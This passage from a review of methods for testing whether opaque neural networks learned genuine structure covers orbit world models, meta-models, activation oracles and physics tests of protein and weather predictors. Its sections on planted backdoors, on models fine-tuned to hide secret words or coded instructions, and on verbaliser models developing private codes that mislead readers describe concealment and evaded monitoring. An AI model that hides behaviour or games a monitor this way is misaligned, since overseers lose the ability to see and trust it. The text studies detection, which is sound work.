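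The first concerned the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more related than any other two, so the network has to learn from data which ones are close together. It had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the trained network's representations of the tokens and got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't locate the planet precisely can't calculate its distance from the sun, or the force, so Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

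This let small errors build up from one predicted position to the next until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers beat those that used tokens at every dataset size tested.

The third change was to limit how many past positions the network could use. If the time steps are short, the last two positions are enough to determine the next one under Newton's laws, whereas fitting an ellipse works better with many positions. To find out what each network had computed, Liu and colleagues used *linear probes*, which test whether a weighted sum of activations can reproduce a known quantity.

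| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given two positions computed forces and the one given 100 computed ellipses, both almost exactly. The second network also predicted more accurately over long periods, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between them by accuracy would therefore favor the network that had not learned Newton's description.

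These simulations were simpler than the earlier ones. The sun always had the same mass and stayed at the centre, so the force on a planet of a given mass depended only on its position. Linear probes also require access to the activations, and they show that a quantity is present but not that the network uses it.

### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes the network, so using it as a test may destroy the knowledge being tested for. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to the network before any fine-tuning. On solar systems outside the training range, the probe's predictions of the force correlated with the true values at 0.91. After fine-tuning, the network's own predictions correlated with them at 0.05. Every star in the fine-tuning data had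 the same mass, whereas star masses in the original training data varied widely. Fine-tuning on such narrow data weakened the network's representation of speed and distance but left its representation of mass intact.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. None of the networks that Internò and colleagues tested had learned to predict a simulated supernova explosion well, and a linear probe recovered almost nothing about the explosion's energy. Fine-tuning the whole network to predict the energy raised the correlation to 0.71, because the network learned the answer from the fine-tuning data.

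The two replies to Vafa and colleagues are fairly compatible. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, well short of the 0.999 that Liu and colleagues reached with a different kind of training, so the original network probably held a rough version of the force. That version may be too rough to extrapolate from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues also have an answer to the charge that fine-tuning damaged the network. People use foundation models by adapting them to new tasks, so if a network loses its physics under ordinary fine-tuning, that matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune it.

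### What a failed probe leaves open

To use the probe, someone has to propose a world model, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. When nobody can explain a network, usually nobody has a suitable model to propose. The imagined pneumonia classifier combines hundreds of faint signs that radiologists do not know, so nobody could write down its states. Radiologists could test the classifier against known anatomy, but it would probably fail because it is supposed to use something else.

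A network that fails the test for Newton's description may still have another sound description. Kepler's ellipses are correct for a single planet orbiting a much heavier sun, and they contain the information needed to work out gravity. If a is half the length of the ellipse, T is the time the planet takes to go round, and r is its distance from the sun, then the planet's acceleration towards the sun is 4π²a³/(T²r²). But a network that represented a, T and r would have to learn this combination from a few examples, and could easily extrapolate in some other way. It would then fail a test on forces but still predict the planet's position years ahead.

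Whether such a network is spurious depends on its intended use. For predicting the positions of planets whose orbits are undisturbed, the ellipse is genuine structure. If a passing star pulls a planet off course, the old ellipse no longer describes its path, but the law of force still holds. Liu and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that only a network with the underlying law would work in conditions far outside its training data.

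A high score is easier to interpret than a low one, provided the fine-tuning dataset is too small to teach the states from scratch. A network that extrapolates by the proposed states across many random tasks is unlikely to do so by accident. A low score could mean that the network relies on shortcuts, but also that it uses a different valid description, has a coarser version of the proposed one, or lost some of its knowledge during fine-tuning.

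### Tests of symmetry and consistency

Some tests rely on knowing which questions are equivalent and don't require a theory of how the answers arise. A *symmetry* is a change to the input that should leave the answer the same or alter it in a known way. For example, rotating a solar system by 30 degrees should rotate the predicted positions by 30 degrees too. The design of Vafa and colleagues' network doesn't guarantee this, because the network receives the horizontal and vertical coordinates as separate tokens. Choosing valid symmetries requires some knowledge of the subject. Turning a chest X-ray by two degrees should not affect the diagnosis, but mirroring it puts the heart on the wrong side, which could.

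These tests can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a classifier gives different diagnoses for an X-ray and a slightly rotated copy in 10% of cases. At least one diagnosis in each of those pairs is wrong, so the classifier's error rate across all the originals and copies is at least 5%.

Chemistry has many equivalent questions of this kind, because chemists can write the same molecule in several ways. In one common notation, both CCO and OCC stand for ethanol. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan, Chen and Cho, which found that language models gave inconsistent predictions for the same molecule in different notations.

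R-IB also tests consistency, and researchers could use it without a complete world model because it requires only pairs of inputs that share a state. For example, two X-rays of the same patient taken a minute apart show the same lungs, so a network fine-tuned on many small invented tasks should give both the same answer on each task. Researchers would also need some pairs that clearly differ, to catch a network that gives every X-ray the same answer.

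A model's answers to different tasks can also contradict each other. A planet's successive positions determine its acceleration, and its acceleration multiplied by its mass is the force on it. Someone who didn't know the law of gravity could therefore compare the forces a network predicts with the forces implied by the orbits it predicts. A large disagreement would show that the network does not use one consistent description for both tasks, but it would not show which answer to trust.

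Researchers with access to a network's activations can check its predictions about itself. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied networks that control simple simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole. Each network turns its observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each action. The paper's measure, *latent rollout consistency*, compares the state a network predicts several steps ahead with the state it infers from its later observations. The measure is an R², so a perfect network scores 1 however far ahead it predicts, and it can be calculated without knowing the machine's true state. Two of the three kinds of network tested could earn high rewards with very low consistency. When the networks had only images, their predictions for the cart and pole went visibly wrong within 30 steps,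 or 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

High consistency is no guarantee either, because a network whose internal state hardly varies can predict it easily. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also check whether the true positions and speeds can be recovered from the internal state, which again requires knowing what to look for. Shortcuts can also be perfectly consistent. A classifier that recognises the hospital would give the same answer for a slightly turned X-ray and for a second X-ray taken a minute later, because the hospital is still the same.

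## Models trained to judge other models

The tests on changed data work best when someone already suspects a particular shortcut, such as the hospital. Researchers have also tried to train programs to recognize flawed models from examples. A *meta-model* is a model that takes another model's weights or activations as input and reports something about that model. The simplest kind is a linear probe, according to *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability*, but many meta-models are large networks. Meta-models learn from examples, whereas the Alignment Research Center deduces its mechanistic estimates from the weights.

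Building a meta-model to detect a flaw takes four steps:

1. Train many networks and plant a known flaw in about half of them.
2. Record each network's weights, or its activations on certain inputs.
3. Train the meta-model to predict from these records which networks have the flaw.
4. Apply it to a network whose status nobody knows.

For example, researchers could train 1,000 pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates, and another 1,000 on X-rays from hospitals with equal rates. A meta-model that learned to tell the two groups apart might detect whether a finished classifier depends on the hospital. It would be much more useful if it also detected flaws that nobody had deliberately introduced, such as a classifier's reliance on chest tubes.

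### Predicting accuracy from weights

Some early studies predicted how well a network would do on new examples. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) predicted the *generalisation gap*, which is a network's accuracy on its training examples minus its accuracy on held-out ones. A large gap is a sign of noise fitting. The paper based its predictions on *margins*, which measure how far each training example is from the point where the network would change its answer. Its predictions correlated very strongly with the true gaps.

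Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, suspected that some of this success came from how the earlier study had split its data. That study had trained three networks with each combination of settings, changing only the random starting point, and had not kept the three together when dividing the networks into training and test sets. The predictor could therefore do well on a test network by matching it to a training network with the same settings.

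To avoid this, Unterthiner and colleagues gave every network different training settings. For each of four datasets, they trained about 30,000 small image networks with 4,970 parameters each. Their best predictor used only 56 statistics, such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer. For networks trained on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, it accounted for 98.4% of the variation in held-out accuracy. A predictor given only the training settings accounted for 93.4%, so most of the variation was predictable without the weights.

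The predictors also worked on networks trained on unfamiliar datasets. The researchers measured this with *Kendall's τ*, the share of pairs of networks ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. It was between 0.60 and 0.80 for these datasets, so about 80–90% of pairs were ranked correctly.

These small networks hardly overfitted, so their training and held-out accuracy were nearly the same, and a predictor could succeed by estimating either one. To separate the two, the researchers applied a predictor to larger networks that did overfit. For the widest of these, the predictor's ranking had a τ of 0.50 with training accuracy but only 0.32 with held-out accuracy. Ranking the networks by training accuracy would have given a τ of 0.64 with held-out accuracy. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that the predictor used training accuracy as a shortcut. Its training had included no examples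 of noise fitting, and it was poor at detecting noise fitting in the larger networks.

The 56 statistics also don't capture what a network computes. If someone shuffled the weights within each layer, the network would almost certainly become useless, but the statistics, and therefore the predicted accuracy, would stay the same. The predictor can work only on networks that come from ordinary training.

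### The 2020 competition

A competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, removed training accuracy as a clue by using only networks that were close to 100% accurate on their training data. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, asked entrants for a program that takes a network and its training data and outputs a number, which should be higher for networks with larger gaps. Entrants received too few networks to train a predictor, so they had to submit a formula or procedure. The final ranking used four sets of networks the entrants had never seen. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and measured how much information the number gave about which of two networks had the larger gap, beyond what could be learned from their training settings.

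The winning measure, from *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020), multiplied two quantities: how tightly a network's activations cluster by class, and the network's error on blends of two training images with the same label. If a network has memorised a wrong label for one of the images, it is likely to misclassify the blend. The measure scored 44.0, 12.6, 9.2 and 25.9 on the four final sets, but 0 on one of the practice sets, which used CIFAR-10.

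*On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tested a method that doesn't examine the network's internals. The researchers trained an image generator on the network's training data, had it produce new labelled pictures, and measured the network's accuracy on them. This method beat every entry from the top three teams on four of the six sets they tried. They left out two other sets because the generator was hard to train on them. On three older collections of networks, the method accounted for 92% to more than 99% of the variation in performance, compared with 81–96% for margins.

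Like description length, these methods all predict the result of a held-out test, so they do not expose shortcuts. A generator trained on the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH would probably reproduce each hospital's image style and pneumonia rate, so the hospital classifier would score well on the generated images too.

### Detecting planted backdoors

A *backdoor*, or *trojan*, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network. The attacker adds a *trigger*, such as a small pattern of pixels, to some training images and gives them a false label. A network trained on these images behaves normally unless the trigger appears. Backdoors are convenient for training meta-models because researchers can plant as many as they like and know which networks have one.

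In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained a meta-model to detect backdoors from the weights of about 4,000 image networks, some clean and some with backdoors. It was more than 99% accurate on new networks with triggers of the same kind. They report "some success" on other kinds of backdoors.

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) trained its meta-model on a broad mixture of attacks to prepare it for unfamiliar ones, and reports that it also detected attacks outside the mixture. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that some methods of this type also search for the most revealing inputs to run through the suspect network, and judge the network by its outputs.

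Even simple meta-models can work. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a linear classifier to the weights and tests it on networks from public contests, including those of TrojAI, a US government research programme. But *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cautions that the signs a backdoor leaves in the weights can vary with the network's task and design. A detector trained on small image classifiers may therefore miss a backdoor in a language model.

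A backdoor resembles a shortcut because the trigger predicts the label only in the altered training data. However, the hospital shortcut affected the classifier's answers on ordinary X-rays and arose from ordinary training on real data. A meta-model that finds backdoors may be useless for finding such shortcuts.

*Be Persistent* (2024) traced groups of connected neurons in networks that had learned shortcuts, and found that the connection patterns differed statistically from those in sound networks. A statistical difference between two groups does not guarantee that anyone can classify a single network correctly, just as height alone is a poor guide to a person's sex even though men are taller than women on average.

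### Language models that read activations

Other meta-models are language models that answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an early method, LatentQA. Researchers give the model under study a prompt that puts it in a known state, for instance by telling it to talk like a pirate, and record its activations. They pair the activations with a question and answer, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and "Like a pirate's". After fine-tuning on many such examples, a second language model can answer questions about new activations.

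Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of questions. Their *activation oracle* is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, prompted with a question and a row of placeholder tokens. Early in the oracle's calculation, the researchers add one recorded activation vector at each placeholder, scaled to the length of the oracle's own vector there. They trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks of predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations.

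They then tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hide something. The oracles' training had not included any fine-tuned models, so these tests were of a new kind for them. In one test, 20 models gave clues to a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another, the models followed secret coded instructions, and the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. *Meta-Models* (2024) had already reported similar transfer in a meta-model that was trained to recognise such things as emotions and languages but could also detect lying.

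An oracle may answer correctly without revealing anything hidden. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the possibility of *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from that, so anyone with the text could do as well. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning models on facts about invented people and recording activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name. When asked for a fact such as the person's favourite food, their oracles were right about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The untrained open models were right about 5% of the time. The oracles had recovered some information that was not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong.

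The oracles also gave answers when they had little evidence, because their training didn't teach them to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety questions in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes a partial remedy, sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes some of the vagueness to the LatentQA training data, where the answers often can't easily be recovered from the activations, so the oracle learns to guess.

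Newer oracles receive more information. The one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads activations from every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters. It was trained on questions about the user and several kinds of text prediction, with no planted flaws. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one language model to explain activations from several different models, whereas most earlier systems could explain only their own.

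**Natural-language autoencoders**, which appeared in 2026, do not need questions with known answers. One language model, the *verbaliser*, describes an activation vector in English. A second, the *reconstructor*, tries to recreate the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the recreated vector is close to the original.

A description can pass this test and still be false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which the descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found a likely cause in artificial tests where the truth was known. The two models developed private codes, so the reconstruction depended on wording that was false when read as ordinary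 English. For example, if the verbaliser always wrote "a letter about ships" for one kind of tax form, the reconstructor could learn what the phrase meant, but a human reader would be misled.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead scores the descriptions against known facts. One test uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages and checks whether the descriptions reveal a writer's native language. To make sure this is hidden knowledge, the researchers also ask the model directly, in 32 different wordings.

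Like a linear probe, an oracle could show that the pneumonia classifier's activations identify the hospital, but not that the diagnosis depends on it.

### How often an alarm is right

A detector's alarms can be mostly false even when its error rates are low. Suppose 2% of models are spurious, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. For 1,000 models, the results would on average be:

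| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are right. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are 49 times as many sound models as spurious ones. If half the models in a test set were spurious, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Researchers often use such balanced sets, so their results can overstate how well a detector would work in practice.

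The alarm is still useful, because it raises the probability that a model is spurious from 2% to 27%, which may justify a more thorough investigation. When the detector raises no alarm, the probability falls to about 0.2%. Reducing false alarms helps most. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of sound models, about 79% of its alarms would be right. If it instead caught every spurious model but still flagged 5% of the sound ones, only 29% of its alarms would be right.

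These calculations assume that the detector's error rates on planted flaws also apply to natural ones. If it caught only 30% of natural flaws, about 11% of the models it flagged would be spurious. A model that the detector didn't flag would still have a 1.5% chance of being spurious, only slightly below the original 2%.

### Who checks the meta-model

A meta-model is usually a network that nobody can explain, so it may rely on a shortcut of its own. A third network trained to check it would have the same problem.

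One likely shortcut for a meta-model is to detect how researchers planted the flaws. If they made the flawed networks by training sound ones a little longer on altered data, the meta-model could learn to detect the extra training. It would then do very well on new networks made the same way, but would miss a shortcut that a network had learned from the start. In *MLDS* (2021), simple classifiers could tell a collection of normal networks from a collection with backdoors for four out of five tasks, but any consistent difference between the two collections would have been enough. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave an obvious trace in a model's activations, so for two of their tests Karvonen and colleagues used models whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary conversation.

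A meta-model's training can also teach it to miss the very thing it should report. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on those models' activations. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be the best at finding "leaf". For models trained only on the word game and willing to give clues, the results were the opposite:

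| Oracle trained on | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% |

Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to name it, so the information had reached the oracle. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training and never helped with any of the questions. Similarly, an oracle trained only on classifiers that recognise the hospital might never mention the hospital.

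A good reply to the worry about an endless series of judges is that a meta-model has a much narrower task than the model it examines, and researchers can score it on cases where they know the truth. A pneumonia classifier has to work on patients at hospitals where nobody has tested it, while a backdoor detector only has to detect whether a network has a backdoor, and researchers can make thousands of new networks to test it on. They can also test a meta-model on a kind of flaw it wasn't trained on. With ten kinds, they could train it on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat this for each kind. If they also varied how they planted the flaws, a meta-model that relied on traces of one method would fail.

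This stops the regress only for flaws similar to those researchers can think of and plant. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) describes a method that needs no planted flaws. It trains many networks on clean data, works out how their weights normally vary, and flags any network outside this range. It found every backdoor in its tests on face recognition. But it needs data known to be clean. If researchers trained the comparison networks on the pooled X-rays, nearly all of them would learn to use the hospital an X-ray came from, and a classifier that did the same would look normal. Theorists have also shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain hidden behaviours from a network's weights.

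The sound networks in the training set matter as much as the flawed ones. If the sound networks all solve simple problems, a meta-model may learn to flag anything complicated, including the imagined classifier that correctly combines hundreds of faint signs of pneumonia. Researchers could correct for this by adding several hundred faint signs of an invented disease to real X-rays and training networks to diagnose it. People might be unable to explain those networks, but the researchers would know which signs were genuine and could check that the networks still worked on X-rays from other hospitals.

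## Opaque predictors of proteins and weather, tested against physics

Researchers already know the truth about networks in which they have planted flaws. A well-tested theory can also give them something known to check a network against. No theory specifies what an X-ray of pneumonia has to look like, but physics limits what proteins and the atmosphere can do. Networks now predict both very accurately, in ways nobody can fully describe. Researchers can test these networks by inventing situations that never occur in the training data and comparing their predictions with what physics allows.

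### Blind contests for protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts many of these shapes from the amino acid sequence about as accurately as laboratories can measure them.

Much of the early evidence for AlphaFold 2 came from CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published, or will soon measure. Teams predict the shapes, and assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes such tests as key to the wide adoption of AlphaFold 2.

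A good result in a blind contest is stronger evidence than a good score on a random held-out split. Proteins that share an ancestor have similar sequences and nearly the same shape. A random split puts these relatives in both the training and test sets, so a network can score well by reproducing a relative's shape. Developers can also keep adjusting a network until it does well on their held-out proteins, which they can't do in a blind contest because they don't have the answers. But many contest proteins also have known relatives, so even a winning network may not capture why a chain folds the way it does.

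### AlphaFold's energy function

AlphaFold 2 receives a protein's sequence and a list of related sequences from other species. If two distant positions on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A network could rely on this pattern without learning any physics. The list plays no part in the folding of a real protein, which happens because some shapes have lower energy than others.

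Roney and Ovchinnikov tested in 2022 whether AlphaFold had learned anything like this energy. They withheld the related sequences, gave the network a single sequence and a candidate shape, and used its output to score the candidate. The scores ranked candidates as accurately as the best existing methods. *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022) reports their finding that AlphaFold can learn a highly accurate energy function and uses the evolutionary data to find a low-energy shape. These data help the search because there are so many possible shapes. If each of 100 links in a chain could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations.

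A network that had only learned what natural proteins usually look like might also rank candidates well, so the result does not prove that the scores represent physical energy. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) compared the intermediate shapes that AlphaFold and similar programs produce with laboratory data on how proteins fold, and found little agreement. The two findings are compatible, because a network could score finished shapes well without modeling the path a protein takes to reach them. *Match and Correct* (2026), which describes a computation that recurs in AlphaFold's layers, cites both papers.

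### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Most drugs are *ligands*, small molecules that attach to a protein. *Co-folding* models predict a protein's shape and its ligand's position together. On one standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 put about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of the correct position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.

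Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. Eleven of its amino acids have side chains close to the ATP. The researchers altered all eleven in three ways:

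- They replaced them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold the ATP.
- They replaced them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

All four models had placed the ATP in the right pocket of the unaltered protein, and AlphaFold 3 was only 0.2 ångströms off. All four kept it in the same position after the glycine substitutions. After the phenylalanine substitutions, some models moved the ATP, but Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold left it entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. The models again put the ATP in its original site after the substitutions with dissimilar amino acids.

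CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor that was not. Three models placed the inhibitor correctly and hardly moved it after any alteration. RoseTTAFold misplaced it even before the alterations. The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 other pairs of proteins and ligands. For each kind of alteration, more than half of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

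To check what should have happened, they simulated the forces between the atoms and estimated how often the ligand would be in its binding site. They did the same for two tests in which they changed the ligand instead of the protein. In one, they added methyl groups to glucose, which makes it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. In the other, they replaced the negatively charged end of ATP with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel.

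| Protein and ligand | Simulated probability of binding |
|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unaltered | 0.61 |
| CDK2 with glycine | 0.42 |
| CDK2 with phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| CDK2 with dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 |
| Glucose, unaltered | 0.91 |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 0.81 |
| Glucose with two methyl groups | 0.06 |
| Glucose with three or more | 0.00 |
| ATP with a charge of +1, +2 or +3 | 0.00 |

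The simulations weaken some of the evidence against the models. In the glycine version, ATP would still bind about 42% of the time, so the models were not clearly wrong to leave it there. The phenylalanine and dissimilar versions are much better evidence of a failure. In the glucose test, Chai-1 moved the glucose away after a single methyl group was added, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group still binds 81% of the time, so Chai-1 moved it too soon. AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually, and Boltz-1 still placed it close to the original site when it carried every methyl group.

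Some of the predictions showed signs of physics. When the charge on the altered ATP reached +3, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 placed it partly outside the pocket, while the other two models' predictions hardly changed. Boltz-1 and Chai-1 also stacked a flat part of the ATP against a flat amino acid that the researchers had introduced. This arrangement is favourable, but the ATP should not have been in that pocket at all.

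Masters and colleagues offer a plausible cause. Most of these models search databases for related sequences and known structures, and a search with eleven altered amino acids will very likely return the same results. The network then receives much the same information and makes much the same prediction. In that case, it is relying on the shortcut "proteins of this family bind ATP here", which works for natural proteins but not for predicting whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding.

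The test is somewhat unfair, because a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere and can indicate uncertainty only through its confidence score. But the scores did not help much. Before the alterations, 78% of AlphaFold 3's high-confidence predictions for the 285 pairs were correct. Afterwards, 42–52% of high-confidence predictions still had the ligand in its original position. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports a related fault in predictions of the protein itself, as well as failures of the confidence scores.

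A model can fail a test of physics and still be useful for finding drugs. According to the introduction to the Mac1 study, early analyses suggested that AlphaFold 2's structures gave less accurate ligand positions than experimental ones. But when researchers used each kind of structure to search for new ligands, they found similar numbers of ligands, and the ligands were of similar quality.

### Proteins designed by GPT-6

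A laboratory can also make and test a protein that did not exist before, so the model cannot have memorised the result. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described such tests for the company's general-purpose models. GPT-6.2 used reasoning and ordinary code to design the shapes of small proteins that should bind to one of five human proteins. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets. Eighteen of the 35 bound IL-17A, and only one bound TrkA.

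All five targets had at least one success, but a single success is weak evidence. If the designs were divided evenly among the targets, about 64 were for TrkA. A laboratory test that wrongly reported binding for 1% of designs that did not bind would then have a 47% chance of producing at least one false success.

The 10.9% rate also depends on three models besides GPT-6.2. One, a specialised model, chose the amino acids for each shape, and the other two selected which designs to make. Running shapes from a different source through the same three models would show how much GPT-6.2 contributed. For comparison, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) cites a rate of 19% from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. Anthropic reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound when its Claude models ran specialised design programs themselves. The targets differed, so these rates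 are only roughly comparable.

The models did better when they started from a known protein. When they generated new amino-acid sequences to fit an existing shape, 85% of the designs succeeded for one target and 62% for another. In a further test, 128 of 182 redesigned antibody fragments bound their target.

The models were much worse at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and about 0.5 usually means the same overall fold, OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38, while ESMFold2, a specialised network, averaged 0.93. GPT-6.2 nevertheless scored 93% on a benchmark for placing ligands, where an older specialised program scored 50%. OpenAI notes that some benchmark scores may partly reflect memorisation, because the structures were public. The laboratory successes are therefore better evidence of real skill than the 93%. They show skill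 at proposing shapes that other tools can turn into working proteins, but this does not extend to working out how a chain folds.

### Disturbing a simulated atmosphere

Conventional weather models solve equations from physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move. Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei, instead learned to predict the weather by training on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) asked whether Pangu-Weather had learned how the atmosphere works or only which weather map tends to follow which.

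Hakim and Masanam disturbed one place in Pangu's simulated atmosphere and watched the effects spread. In the real atmosphere, effects travel at limited speeds, but nothing in Pangu's training enforced this, so they expected a local disturbance to change the simulated weather everywhere at once.

Their starting point was the average atmosphere for a season, x̄, which is smoother than any day in the training data. If N is the network, it would change this average by N(x̄) − x̄ in one step. The researchers subtracted that change each time:

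x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − (N(x̄) − x̄) + f

Here x(t) is the atmosphere's state at step t, and f is a steady push, which was zero in three of the four experiments. Without a disturbance, the atmosphere stays at x̄, so any change is an effect of the disturbance.

One experiment added an area of low pressure about five kilometres above the North Pacific but left the wind and everything else at the winter average. Air should start to flow into the low, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it to the right until it circles the low. After one hour, the network's wind was blowing inward at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, it had reached about 10 metres per second and turned clockwise, and after six it was nearly circling the low. This timing is consistent with physics. The wind turned more slowly at the equator, where the effect of rotation vanishes, and it turned in opposite directions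 north and south of the equator, as it should.

Another experiment placed areas of low pressure over the tropical Atlantic in late summer. If the pressure was less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) below average, no storm developed. Deeper lows quickly grew into hurricanes and took a familiar path to the northwest. Real hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, and when the researchers removed all the moisture from the air, the storm died out.

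The other two experiments also gave textbook results. Slight, steady heating near the equator produced a known pattern of winds and sent waves into both hemispheres, with stronger waves in the winter hemisphere. A disturbance east of Japan became a train of storms across the Pacific in winter, but developed much less in summer.

These results are hard to explain if the network only matches whole weather maps, because it had never seen maps like these. But the comparison is only qualitative. Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments themselves and did not run them on a physics-based model. The moisture result could come from a learned association between humid air and hurricanes, which would give the same answer without calculating heat. Pangu also consists of four separately trained networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and when a forecast switches between them, its rates of change jump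 in a way no physical law would produce.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network can extend what it learns from weaker storms to stronger ones. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but has never been observed. Waiting for one would take too long, so Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data to make them unfamiliar to the network.

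They used FourCastNet, another network trained on ERA5. They prepared five training sets from 1979–2015 and trained five networks on each, from different random starting points. They then tested the networks on 20 tropical cyclones of Category 5, the highest category, from 2018–2023. Lower pressure at the centre means a stronger storm, and in ERA5 a central pressure below 970 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 5.

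| Removed from training | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% of the data, sparing strong storms | About the same |
| All data with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (roughly Categories 3–5) | Pressure hardly fell below 980 hPa |
| The same, but only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic | Pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many storms in that ocean |

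Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on strong storms reached Category 5, about a day late. Networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover to Category 3. When they started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they weakened it towards the range in that data. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

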